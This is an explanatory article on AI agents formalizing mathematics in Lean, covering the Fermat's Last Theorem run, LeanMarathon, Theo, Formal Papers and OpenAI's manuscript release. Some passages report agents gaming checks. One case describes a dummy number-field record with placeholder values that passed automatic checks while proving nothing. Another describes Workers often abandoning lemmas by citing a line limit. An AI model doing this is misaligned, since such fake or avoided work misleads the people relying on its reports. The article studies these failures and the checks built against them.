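Agents have trouble working on a large proof together when all the lemmas are in shared files, each with a `sorry` for them to replace. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that get worse as a project grows. When an agent changes a lemma, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only the proof has changed. Agents who edit the same files also interfere with one another. Earlier projects managed this with the version-control system Git, but every change had to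 wait for a maintainer or a coordinating agent to merge it.

Prove2Me, a platform that Peng designed with colleagues at Columbia and elsewhere, avoids shared files. It stores each theorem on a "card" with a formal statement, the imports it needs and a description in ordinary language, and keeps proofs in separate files. A proof must have exactly the type of the statement on the card and may not contain `sorry` or new axioms. An agent that thinks a statement is false can submit a proof of its negation instead.

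Like LEAP's sketches, a proof may also rely on lemmas that nobody has proved yet, by importing their cards. Chen, Lu and colleagues call this a proof-sketch, and their example is Hao Huang's 2019 theorem about the n-dimensional cube. Each corner of the cube has n neighbours. Huang proved that if you choose more than half of the corners, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. The sketch relies mainly on three lemmas:

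- a certain matrix that records which corners are neighbours has √n as half of its eigenvalues;
- if you delete fewer than half of the rows, and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is still at least √n (a consequence of Cauchy's interlacing theorem);
- the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is never greater than the largest number of neighbours.

Once Lean has accepted the sketch, an agent can prove any of the lemmas without downloading or compiling the rest. When the last lemma is proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved. LEAP works within a single system, but on Prove2Me, agents belonging to different people can work on the same graph.

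Nobody can edit a statement after its publication, so a proof that imports it cannot break later. If the statement turns out to be wrong, someone has to publish a new one. In the project on Huang's theorem, for example, one agent based a sketch on a lemma that another agent then disproved, and the first agent published a corrected version with the missing boundary condition.

In the Fermat run, the graph stored much of the information that the agents had previously failed to remember. Agents could query it for open statements that were ready to work on. They could also search its descriptions for an existing lemma before writing a new one, which according to Anthropic led to a simpler proof. The evidence that Prove2Me made the difference is a comparison of failed attempts with one success, reported by the company that employs the platform's designer. But that explanation is consistent with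 the cause of the earlier failures, in which the same model had not lacked mathematical ability.

### Eleven days in August

The run began in the early hours of August 7. By the end of the second day the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems, and by the sixth day more than 10,000. They were poor at predicting how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part, and they finished it that evening. Later, an agent spent two hours and 16 minutes on a step listed in the plan as taking weeks, mostly because one of the agent's earlier proofs already contained the difficult part.

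Before working on a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true. Some of the excerpts Anthropic published from the agents' reasoning show how these reviews went wrong. About an hour and a half before the end of the run, an agent discovered that it had approved a false lemma. The lemma concerned two maps into a geometric object whose points can be added together. The agent had assumed that if the maps agree after multiplication by some number r, they must be the same map. The same assumption fails on a clock face, where one o'clock and seven o'clock are different positions but doubling either gives two o'clock. The agent found its own mistake while working through another agent's objection to the lemma, and decided to post a correction.

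A false lemma of this kind could have wasted time, but it could not have made the final theorem wrong, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. If any intermediate statement or definition in the project has an unintended meaning but still helps to prove the final theorem, the proof is still valid. People therefore only had to make sure that the final theorem was stated correctly.

This holds only for a project with a single goal. For papers and textbooks, where several statements matter, Prove2Me requires whoever proposes the project to confirm each important statement individually. The proposer does not have to read Lean, because an agent that has not seen the original text translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, and the proposer compares that translation with the original.

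### Checking the proof

At 10 p.m. on August 17, Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. A team member asked in the group chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized, and an agent replied that it was only "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had compiled each proof separately and assumed the statements it imported. A mistake in the platform's records could have attached a proof to the wrong statement or let two lemmas rely on each other.

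The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later it built them as one Lean project, in which circular imports are impossible. The build stops with an error unless the final theorem depends on exactly Lean's three standard axioms, with no `sorry` anywhere. The final statement matches the corrected version of Buzzard's example above, except that it also requires c to be positive, which changes nothing. The build then derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from this final statement.

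Anthropic also ran the comparator, using a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and nanoda, an external checker. Nanoda is a separate implementation of Lean's kernel in a different language, Rust. The team had modified it slightly to make it faster, without changing its rules. It accepted the entire proof.

An outsider needs unusual hardware to repeat any of this. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code before the announcement. As he describes in Xena, he tried to compile it in a sandbox on his own computer, which quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 cores and about 500 GB of memory, and he successfully compiled the code and ran the comparator on it. Compilation took nearly 20 times as long as for Mathlib. Anthropic reports that a complete build on a machine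 of this size takes 5 hours and 52 minutes.

Anyone can download the proof, but most mathematicians would have to rent a large server to check it. For now they rely on the few people who have checked it. Buzzard's account is the most useful because he ran the check himself and does not work for Anthropic.

### What the proof adds

Buzzard says the checked proof adds "essentially nothing" mathematically. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was correct, and he says most number theorists were 100% sure. As far as he can tell, the agents followed the early literature faithfully and contributed no new ideas.

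He was impressed that AI could formalize so much difficult material from beginning to end. If that takes 11 days, he expects mathematicians to start formalizing new research as they produce it. He also expects machines to expose incomplete arguments in his own field, where some papers assume results that are "known to the experts" but may not be written down anywhere. Fermat's Last Theorem was an easy test in this respect, because experts had spent three decades studying and simplifying its proof. An agent that formalizes a less familiar paper may have to find missing arguments as well as translate existing ones.

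The agents proved the results of Mazur, Ribet, Wiles, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs, and the documentation warns readers not to cite them as formalizations of the general theorems. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the papers. One agent reported the differences, and another checked the report against both texts.

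The clearest example is the word "modular". Darmon, Diamond and Taylor call a curve modular based on its geometry, for example if a certain other curve maps onto it. The Lean definition requires only a modular form whose coefficients match the curve's solution counts for most primes. The two definitions are equivalent, but this is a deep theorem, and Asher did not find it in the code. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't need the equivalence, but someone who wanted to use the Lean result to obtain the geometric map would have to prove it first. Asher found no mathematical errors in either the papers or the code.

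### Reading and reusing 13 million lines

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude how its proof compared with the Imperial project's code and what would keep it out of Mathlib. Claude replied that the proof consists of 60,474 files, almost entirely machine-written, with machine-generated names and no comments. The agents had written notes, but these mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and Anthropic removed them before publication.

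Much of the code is repetition. By Claude's count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This happened because the agents proved each card in isolation and usually couldn't see the small lemmas written for other cards.

The code is also hard to maintain. When the team moved it from Lean 4.30 to Lean 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs. Mathlib's contributors make such repairs all the time, but on a much smaller library written to be easy to change. Mathlib also requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, and nobody could claim to understand all of this proof.

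Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. The run supports this in one sense, since the agents built tens of thousands of theorems on one another. But they worked with fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib, and they only needed each statement to be proved. People who want to learn from a proof or generalize it need readable code. For them, the files are most promising as a reference for writing new, general versions of the missing definitions. Buzzard is continuing his own project for similar reasons. He had promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which differs from the one the agents formalized.

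*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and their proof was one-seventh as long, so some of the original 13 million lines were unnecessary. The agents worked without Prove2Me or a researcher's instructions. One agent assigned work to the other 999, and they coordinated through Git and an ordinary database in which they claimed tasks and left notes.

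But the agents in this second run had a head start. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Finding suitable definitions and milestones had been a large part of the original work. The agents also ran on a newer model. The experiment shows that a much shorter proof exists and that general tools can coordinate 1,000 agents once a good plan is available, but it doesn't show whether the agents could have produced that plan.

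### Three subscriptions and three days

Few research groups could afford six billion tokens, so Anthropic's researchers also tried a smaller project, formalizing Vinogradov's three-primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Its proof uses the Hardy–Littlewood circle method, in which an integral counts the ways to write an odd number N as a sum of three primes. The proof shows that this integral is positive when N is large. Agents running on three personal Claude Max subscriptions completed the formalization in three days, collaborating entirely through Prove2Me.

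Other users of the platform have had similar results. Chen, Lu and colleagues report that six agents on two people's subscriptions formalized material from a textbook on bandit algorithms, a topic in machine learning, in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines of Lean for about $400. Earlier in 2026, a group at Meta used about 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to formalize a combinatorics textbook in 130,000 lines. The prices are not directly comparable, because Meta's estimate is for metered use and the Prove2Me users paid a flat monthly fee. They also had newer models, and Chen, Lu and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the saving came from the models and how much from the platform.

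## The Erdős–Graham paper and others: gaps that formalization exposed

Recent papers have had far fewer readers than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and AI systems may have helped write some of them. When agents formalize such a paper and cannot prove one of its lemmas, the paper itself may be wrong.

### Why an agent gets stuck

An agent can fail to prove a lemma because the lemma is hard, because the formal statement differs from what the author wrote, or because the author made a mistake. Lean reports an unsolved goal in every case. More attempts help only if the lemma is true, so an agent that never questions the statement can use up all its attempts trying to prove something false.

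The cheapest test is to look for a counterexample. Suppose an agent is stuck on the claim that 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is at most 3·log N for every N from 1 upwards:

```
import Mathlib

def SumBound : Prop :=
  ∀ N : ℕ, 1 ≤ N →
    ∑ n ∈ Finset.range N, 1 / ((n : ℝ) + 1) ≤ 3 * Real.log N
```

Before trying cleverer tactics, the agent can put in small numbers. For N = 1 the sum is 1 and log 1 is 0, so the claim becomes 1 ≤ 0. The agent can then have Lean confirm that the claim is false:

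```
theorem sumBound_is_false : ¬ SumBound := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 1 le_rfl
  norm_num at h1
```

The bound does hold for N ≥ 2. Either the paper includes that condition and the agent omitted it when translating the statement into Lean, or the paper claims the bound for N ≥ 1 and is wrong. Lean's result for the formal statement is the same in both cases, so somebody has to check the paper. A search that finds no counterexample is even less conclusive, because a claim can hold for every small number and fail for a large one.

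The fault can also lie in a definition far from the lemma. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents formalized a logic textbook. One of the book's rules turns a proof of P(y) into a proof that P holds for everything, if no assumption mentions y. Without that condition, someone could assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even. The book gives the condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the faulty rule. The agent later failed repeatedly to prove a theorem about the rules and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert found the missing condition by tracing the theorem's dependencies.

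Feng and colleagues' system looks for such faults before agents prove anything that depends on a declaration. Other agents try to prove the declaration's negation, or to find a degenerate object that meets the definition. If they succeed, an agent repairs the declaration and redoes the proofs that used it. These checks still missed the faulty rule. The human experts on the project spent about six person-months and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, assumptions and theorems.

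### Four kinds of agent and a changing plan

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, gave the work of planning, checking, proving and repairing to separate agents. The agents share a blueprint in the form of a single Lean file. Each lemma in it has a formal statement, the same statement in ordinary mathematical prose, and a written proof that cites the lemmas it uses. At first every Lean proof is a `sorry`. The blueprint keeps changing during the run, as agents split lemmas that are too large and correct those that are wrong. There are four roles:

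- The Blueprinter reads the paper and writes the first version of the blueprint.
- The Target-Reviewer compares the formal statements of the main theorems with statements that people have supplied, and reports any mismatch.
- A Worker takes one lemma whose dependencies already have proofs. It either proves the lemma or files an issue, a report that describes what is wrong with it.
- The Refiner reads the issues alongside the paper and repairs the affected part of the blueprint.

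Before attempting a proof, a Worker checks the formal statement for errors. It compares the statement with the prose, checks whether later lemmas can use it, and then tries to refute it with numerical tests and boundary cases where the statement allows them. During the proof, the Worker may add helper lemmas but cannot change the statement, because the editing tool blocks changes outside the Worker's own part of the file. It may file an issue for a specific defect, such as a counterexample, but not because the proof is long.

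Workers never see the paper, but the Refiner does. It must classify every defect as either "drift", where the blueprint has departed from a sound argument in the paper, or a "source gap", where the paper's own argument is incomplete, ambiguous or false. If a repair breaks an existing Lean proof, the Refiner must discard the whole proof and leave a `sorry` for another Worker, so it can't patch an old proof to fit a new statement.

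A change enters the shared file only if it passes automatic checks. The file must compile, and each written proof must cite the same lemmas that its Lean code uses. The checks also reject any lemma that no later result needs, since agents tend to leave such lemmas behind when they stop working toward the theorem.

### Errors the agents had introduced

Zhang and colleagues' main test was *Irrationality of rapidly converging series* (2026), by Kevin Barreto and four co-authors. In 1980 Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational when the whole numbers aₙ grow doubly exponentially. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia proved in 2025 that it must. The paper extends this result to a much more general theorem and constructs sequences for which a similar sum is rational.

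The agents, all running on GPT-5.5 without web access, completed Lean proofs of the paper's four main theorems. The work took 19 rounds and 58 Workers, and cost $257 at list prices. All 16 issues that reached the Refiner concerned either the blueprint's Proposition 9, which bounds what remains of the series after its first terms, or its lemma about nested intervals, on which the rational examples depend.

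Most of the repairs corrected drift. One lemma bounded a finite sum by an expression containing a logarithm, but its hypotheses allowed the logarithm to be 0 while the sum stayed positive. A Worker substituted such values and got 1 ≤ 0, as in the toy example above. Another inequality reduced to 4/3 ≤ 2/3. The Refiner had to correct the hypotheses in both cases. The first error was only in the blueprint, so it is not evidence against the paper.

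Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), by Boris Alexeev, Terence Tao and others, which settles several of Erdős's conjectures about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Some mistranslations of this paper made a statement too easy to prove. Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge, so the formal version of one upper bound held even for a divergent series. The agents had to add the hypothesis that the series converges. Another statement was supposed to describe a particular random process on the whole numbers, but a process that never moves also satisfied it. An agent that looked for mistranslations only after a proof failed would miss errors like these, so the Workers examine a statement before they try to prove it.

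The same paper contains a lemma that was true but hard to prove. It states that the Dirichlet eta function, 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, increases with s. Lean's automatic tactics could not determine the sign of the derivative, and Mathlib had no such result. One workaround led to a false inequality, which ruled out that approach but did not disprove the lemma. The Refiner then returned to the paper's argument, a one-sentence comparison of probability distributions. Over five rounds, it added successively deeper lemmas until the Workers could prove them all.

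Zhang and colleagues counted the diagnoses for the largest run, which covered two more of the conjectures in the same paper. The Refiner found 32 faulty areas and attributed 26 to drift and six to the paper. In those six places, the paper had left out work that Lean needed. "A routine calculation" took about 14 lemmas, and a step introduced with "an induction gives" took 22. The Refiner made these classifications itself, and they concern one paper, so they can't show how often published proofs contain errors. They do suggest checking an agent's own translation first when it reports that a lemma is wrong.

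### The gap in Case C

One issue in the Erdős–Graham run was a real gap in the paper. Case C of the proof of Proposition 9 needs a stretch of the sequence in which every term aₙ is at least eⁿ. The paper chooses an index R, a "Borel peak", whose definition guarantees that the next term is large enough. It then chooses P, the last index before R at which the term is too small. After that, it uses aₙ ≥ eⁿ for every n from P + 1 to R + 1.

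Suppose R is 10 and P is 6. The proof then needs the bound for n = 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. It holds for 7, 8 and 9, because 6 was the last failure before 10, and it holds for 11, because 10 is a peak. But nothing guarantees it for 10. The peak condition concerns only the following term, and Case C explicitly allows a₁₀ to be smaller than e¹⁰.

A Worker noticed that this step had no justification and filed an issue. The Refiner changed the lemma that selects the two indices to allow P = R. If a₁₀ is too small in the example, P becomes 10 and the stretch shrinks to n = 11, where the peak supplies the bound. The proposition still follows, and the kernel accepted the complete proof. The theorem was therefore correct, but the written proof needed a small repair at an important point. Zhang and colleagues don't mention a reply from the paper's authors.

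The Aristotle system worked on the same paper for 40 hours but left Proposition 9 and the construction with nested intervals unproved. Its report described them as the paper's "deepest mathematical content" and too difficult to automate. That difficulty may well be why it failed, but nothing in the report indicated that one of the two contained a step that doesn't follow.

An earlier version of LeanMarathon had failed on this paper. Its Refiner could not see the paper, so when a Worker got stuck, the Refiner could not tell a faulty translation from a gap in the source. It invented new theory that moved the blueprint further and further from the paper. Workers could also give up on a lemma if they estimated that its proof would exceed a fixed number of lines, and they often used this excuse. After 12 days and 137 issues, the file still contained 26 `sorry`s and none of the four theorems had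 a proof. Zhang and colleagues then let the Refiner read the paper and dropped the line limit, and the new version finished in about three days. They conclude that both changes were necessary, but they made the changes together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### A counterexample to a lemma by Pham

In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) present Theo, a system that must follow the proof in the paper it formalizes. Their instructions told the agents that a correct proof by another route was "useless". An agent free to choose its route can bypass a faulty step without anyone noticing, as happened with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Theo's agents may assume results that the paper cites from earlier work, which Lean then lists as axioms, but they must prove whatever the paper proves.

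LeanMarathon allows no such axioms, which limits the papers it can handle. Zhang and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which relies on number theory that Mathlib lacks. The agents represented a number field, a basic object in that theory, by a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The code passed every automatic check but proved nothing real. The run stalled later, when the geometric part needed properties that the dummy did not have. Theo completed a proof of the same result by taking two cited theorems as axioms.

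Theo tests a new definition by having its agents list well-known facts about the object and try to prove them. If they can't, the definition may be wrong or awkward, and an agent rewrites it. When a proof fails, the agent responsible has to explain why. If a hypothesis is missing, Theo looks for an additional lemma that could supply it. If a lemma is too weak or contradicts something else, an agent restates it. If the agent is stuck, Theo can split the goal into smaller ones.

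The most serious gap the system found was in the conference version of Pham's *A sharp version of Talagrand's selector process conjecture* (2024), published at STOC 2025, a leading theoretical computer science conference. The paper studies families of subsets of a finite set X. A cover of a family is a collection of sets such that every member of the family contains at least one set in the collection. A set with k elements has weight pᵏ, where p is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and a family is "p-small" if it has a cover with total weight at most 1/2.

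A fractional cover gives each set a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights of the sets inside any member of the family must add up to at least 1. Fractional covers are easier to find, and one of Pham's two main theorems converts them into ordinary covers. If the family has a fractional cover that has cost at most 1/2 and uses only sets with up to t elements, then it also has an ordinary cover with cost at most 1/2 when p is replaced with the smaller number cp/log t, where c is a constant.

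Pham's proof takes random samples of X. For each member of the family, it selects small pieces, called fragments, to add to the samples. According to Lemma 2.6, the fragments always lie inside certain sets that can be determined from the enlarged samples alone, without knowing which elements were added. The proof of Lemma 2.9 uses this to bound the number of different fragments.

While formalizing this argument, Theo found that Lemma 2.6 is false as stated. For a counterexample, let X contain the numbers from 0 to 12, let the family consist of {0, 1, 2} and the ten single-element sets {3}, {4}, …, {12}, and take p = 1/16. The only sets that can cover {3} are {3}, which has weight 1/16, and the empty set, which has weight 1. The same holds for the other nine single-element sets, so any cover has total weight at least 10/16. This is more than 1/2, so the family is not p-small and Pham's argument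 should apply to it. But a computer search through the possible fragments showed that the smallest choice violates Lemma 2.6.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues located the mistake in the proof of Lemma 2.6. The proof shrinks a fragment and assumes that the result still meets all the requirements, but this needs a condition that the paper doesn't state and that can fail. Without Lemma 2.6, the count in the proof of Lemma 2.9 can miss some fragments, so the proof no longer establishes the bound.

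The bound may still be true. Refuting it would require an example in which the bound itself fails, and the 13-element family is not known to be one. Theo's agents could not find a correct proof of the bound either, so they added it as an axiom and proved everything else. Lean has therefore checked only that Pham's two main theorems follow if the bound holds.

Pham has since written a longer journal version with changed definitions and a new proof. The property from Lemma 2.6 is now Lemma 2.7. Its proof again removes an element from a fragment, but usually moves it into the next one, and then checks that each requirement still holds. Before giving the proof, Pham explains that this is difficult because shrinking an early fragment can leave elements uncovered that no change to the later ones would cover. Pham describes the changes in the journal version as simplifying the proof and strengthening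 the result, and does not mention the reported gap, so it is unclear whether they were a response to it. The counterexample applies to the older definitions, and Theo's formalization does not cover the new proof.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalized the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from STOC conferences. They report an invalid proof only in Pham's, but they chose the papers themselves, and seven are too few to give an error rate. They found smaller problems in a paper by Nikolai Gravin and Jianhao Jia about where to place a facility that serves many people. One theorem includes the claim that a certain function never decreases, but the paper bases this only on a graph, so the formal statement leaves it out. Two other theorems involve adding cn copies of a predicted location to the data, rounded down, where n is the number of people and c is a fraction. With n = 10 and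 c = 0.25, this gives two copies instead of 2.5, and the guarantee as stated can fail. The formal versions therefore assume that cn is a whole number.

### Authors who check their own papers

Some mathematicians now use formalization to look for such problems before anyone else reads their papers. Taylor, who works on differential equations and Banach lattices, took a course on Lean in autumn 2025 and says they were probably the worst student in it. In February 2026 a collaborator, Jaume de Dios Pont, suggested using language models to formalize their work, and within a month the two had formalized two joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen people in their research community have since checked papers this way. Taylor estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough to learn to judge whether a formalization states the right theorem.

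The checks also change how Taylor does research. A paper on differential equations can run to more than 100 pages and usually has five or six largely independent parts, which must all fit together at the end. Taylor's group uses Lean proofs of finished parts as "checkpoints", so it can take more risks with the rest. An agent can write nearly all the code for these checkpoints, but a person guides the definitions and statements when Taylor wants to explore how a proof or a whole field fits together.

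Formalization has recently become much easier. Liehr and colleagues write that in February and March they had to design special workflows and tools for the models, most of which they no longer need. Their guide has a basic set of prompts for papers of up to 150 pages that need no background beyond Mathlib. They accept ugly code as long as it compiles, but they insist that the author read the formal statement. The author decided what the theorem was supposed to say, so they are well placed to check this. They can also quickly tell whether a lemma that an agent calls false is a mistake in the paper or whether the agent overlooked a condition.

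### Formal Papers

In early December 2026, Google published formalizations of thousands of papers whose authors had not asked for them. The project, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, shows each paper's statements beside their Lean versions. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026), an outside count on December 5 found 27,939 papers, most of them recent preprints in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 4 did at least some of the work. The code contains no `sorry`, but where a paper relies on a known theorem that nobody has formalized, the project adds the theorem as an axiom, which it calls a "megatheorem", and lists it in the paper's records.

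When the agents could not prove a statement, they sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check it. These results appear under "Refuted Key Results". 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that 1,109 papers have such an entry. For example, several theorems in a paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits, reaches its lowest value somewhere. The counterexample is a curve that keeps falling towards 0 as x grows without reaching it. The agents added the missing condition, proved corrected versions of the theorems, and classified the problem in their notes as a repairable gap.

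Each of the 1,109 entries records a discrepancy, which does not necessarily mean that the paper is wrong. As Radar Digital reports, a discrepancy can also come from an unstated assumption, a convention that specialists take for granted, or a mistranslation. Google DeepMind warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals and whether the agents' remarks about the papers are right. In LeanMarathon's largest run, mistranslations and similar drift accounted for most of the faults, and the Refiner could use the paper to sort them out. For Formal Papers, this sorting has barely begun. The records that 新智元 describes have two labels, one indicating that an agent has reviewed the formalization and the other that nobody has contacted the authors.

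## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: which results were checked

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, with Lean code for some of them. An AI model wrote these manuscripts, whereas people wrote the papers that Google's agents formalized. When Taylor's colleagues formalize a paper, its author can say what each theorem was supposed to mean. OpenAI's manuscripts have no human author who can explain this, so outsiders have to judge both the papers and the code.

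### What OpenAI released

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes a public GitHub repository that sorts the manuscripts into 372 families, each built around one open problem or a few related ones. Family 376, about fluid flows that carry out computations, has nine manuscripts. Some manuscripts are 170 pages or longer.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 major open problems. The company counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and says that the papers settle special cases of another 27%. The papers address the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, and include a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that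 each result used, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

In its announcement, OpenAI says that it is sharing Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" and will add more as it obtains them. The announcement also mentions a protocol for revising papers, but the warning about errors is in the repository's README. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release's papers on computer science and neighbouring fields, quotes the README's warning that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Xie found that OpenAI's catalogue of the formalizations gives their review status as "unchecked".

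### One sign error, three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, less than 24 hours after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other papers used. At least one of the three was about Weil classes, a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture in geometry.

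A wrong sign can do this much damage because many theorems apply only under a condition. Suppose a theorem requires a certain sign to be +1, and a paper computes the sign as +1 when it is really −1. In a written proof, the author can cite the theorem and carry on, but an agent working in Lean would have to prove that −1 equals 1 before it could use the theorem, and it would get stuck.

Buzzard points out in Xena that none of the three papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the formalized papers are more reliable, because there was only one underlying error and more than half of the papers had no Lean code. The error would probably have turned up among those papers even if formalization made no difference. Lean would not have accepted the faulty step, which is a stronger reason to trust the formalized results.

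By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal for mathematics at the frontier. They don't mention whether any of the 14 had Lean code. Even if some did, a repair to the paper would not mean the code was wrong. In the Erdős–Graham paper, for example, the written proof had a gap but the theorem was correct.

The withdrawals also show how an error can spread through the release, because its papers rely on one another. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. A 62-page paper in the release argues that no algorithm can. The paper has no Lean code and depends on two other new results in the release. Xie notes that one of these, on Fontaine–Mazur modularity, also has no Lean code and relies on an unrefereed preprint from August. A serious mistake in any of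 these papers could leave the answer to Hilbert's problem without a proof.

### How much of the release has Lean code

Figures for the share of formalized work differ in what they measure. Buzzard's figure of around 45% is the share of papers that come with some Lean code, which would be about 325 of the 722. Leech and colleagues' figure of 42% is the share of top-line results with Lean proofs that they describe as complete. Buzzard also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which is fewer than the number of papers with code, presumably because several papers can be about the same theorem.

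| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| about 45% | Xena | papers, out of 722, with any Lean code |
| 42% | Leech and colleagues | top-line results with a Lean proof described as complete |
| 290 | Xena | theorems with Lean code |
| about 38 of the 290 | Xena | theorems whose code does not state the paper's main result |
| 19 of 38 | Xie | selected prominent families whose main result has a "formalized" label |

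Part of the confusion comes from the repository. Xie examined 38 families, chosen because their problems are well known, and labelled the main result in 19 of them as formalized. For four of these 19, the code or documentation was in the repository but the catalogue did not list the result, so a count based on the catalogue would have missed them. One of the four is the theorem that the irrationality exponent of π is 2, which limits how closely fractions can approximate π. Its Lean development has 867 files. The totals also change as OpenAI adds code, and a month passed between Leech and colleagues' count and Buzzard's.

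None of the figures tells a reader how many proofs someone outside OpenAI has compiled.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about a repository of AI-written Lean code before treating it as evidence that a paper is correct:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Which axioms does the proof use?
- Does a second checker agree?

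On November 12, he wrote in Xena that many of OpenAI's papers had not yet gone through all four tests. He had no reason to think that any of the tests would fail.

In about 38 of the 290 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, so it cannot be evidence for that theorem. OpenAI never said that the code in these cases stated the main theorem. Some of the code proves only intermediate results, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the release before some formalizations were finished.

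Buzzard's example is paper 194, on Lech's conjecture. The conjecture concerns the multiplicity of a local ring, a whole number that measures how badly behaved a geometric object is near a point. A curve has multiplicity 1 at a smooth point and 2 where it crosses itself. In 1960 Christer Lech conjectured that this number never goes down when a ring is extended in a well-behaved way called flat. The paper claims a proof with no restriction on dimension, characteristic or residue field. But the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not Lech's conjecture, though Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement already. Even if the code compiles, uses only the standard axioms and passes a second checker, it doesn't give a Lean proof of the conjecture.

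The gap can be easier to see when the result is a number. Family 266 is about mutually unbiased bases, sets of quantum measurements in which the result of one gives no information about the result of another. The family's title is "Three mutually unbiased bases in dimension six", but one of the companion results with Lean code is only that there are at most five. The amount of code also doesn't show whether the main result was checked. Family 263, on how many electrons an atom can hold, has more than 1,000 Lean files for companion results and none for the main one.

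Elsewhere, the code states the main theorem but leaves out a condition, as Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *LeanReviewBench* for a manuscript listed as HyperbolicObstruction. The manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles, but the Lean version does not require two dimensions. OpenAI acknowledges this in its notes on the scope of the code. Whether such an omission matters depends on the kind of theorem. If a theorem says that every two-dimensional complex has some property, removing the condition makes it stronger, so a Lean proof also covers the original. If the theorem says that a two-dimensional complex with the property exists, removing the condition makes it weaker, because a five-dimensional example would satisfy it.

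Some statements are short enough for a reader to check in minutes. Family 003 shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long. In Lean, the claim about the zeta function can be written like this:

```
import Mathlib

def ZetaStrip : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, 7 / 8 < s.re → riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

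Here `ℂ` is the type of complex numbers and `s.re` is the real part of s. The definition of `riemannZeta` comes from Mathlib, so people have reviewed it. The true zeta function is infinite at s = 1, but Mathlib gives it a value there by convention. The statement would be false if that value were 0, but it is about −0.98. OpenAI's own version of the statement takes nine lines, which Leech and colleagues think leaves little room for rigging. Other formal statements in recent work rest on thousands of lines of new definitions, which take much more work to read.

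The second and third questions are easier to answer because OpenAI supplied challenge files, solutions and configurations for the comparator. Someone with a large enough computer can run the comparator to check whether the code compiles and whether the proof uses only the permitted axioms. Xie found configurations that permit only the standard axioms.

But OpenAI wrote both the challenges and the solutions, so a reader first has to check the challenge file against the paper. Without that check, the comparator confirms only that OpenAI's code proves the statement OpenAI chose, as it would for paper 194.

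Answering the fourth question requires changing the settings. The configurations Xie inspected turn off the optional recheck with nanoda, the external checker that Anthropic used on its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who runs the files as supplied therefore checks the proofs only with Lean's own kernel.

### Who has tested the code since

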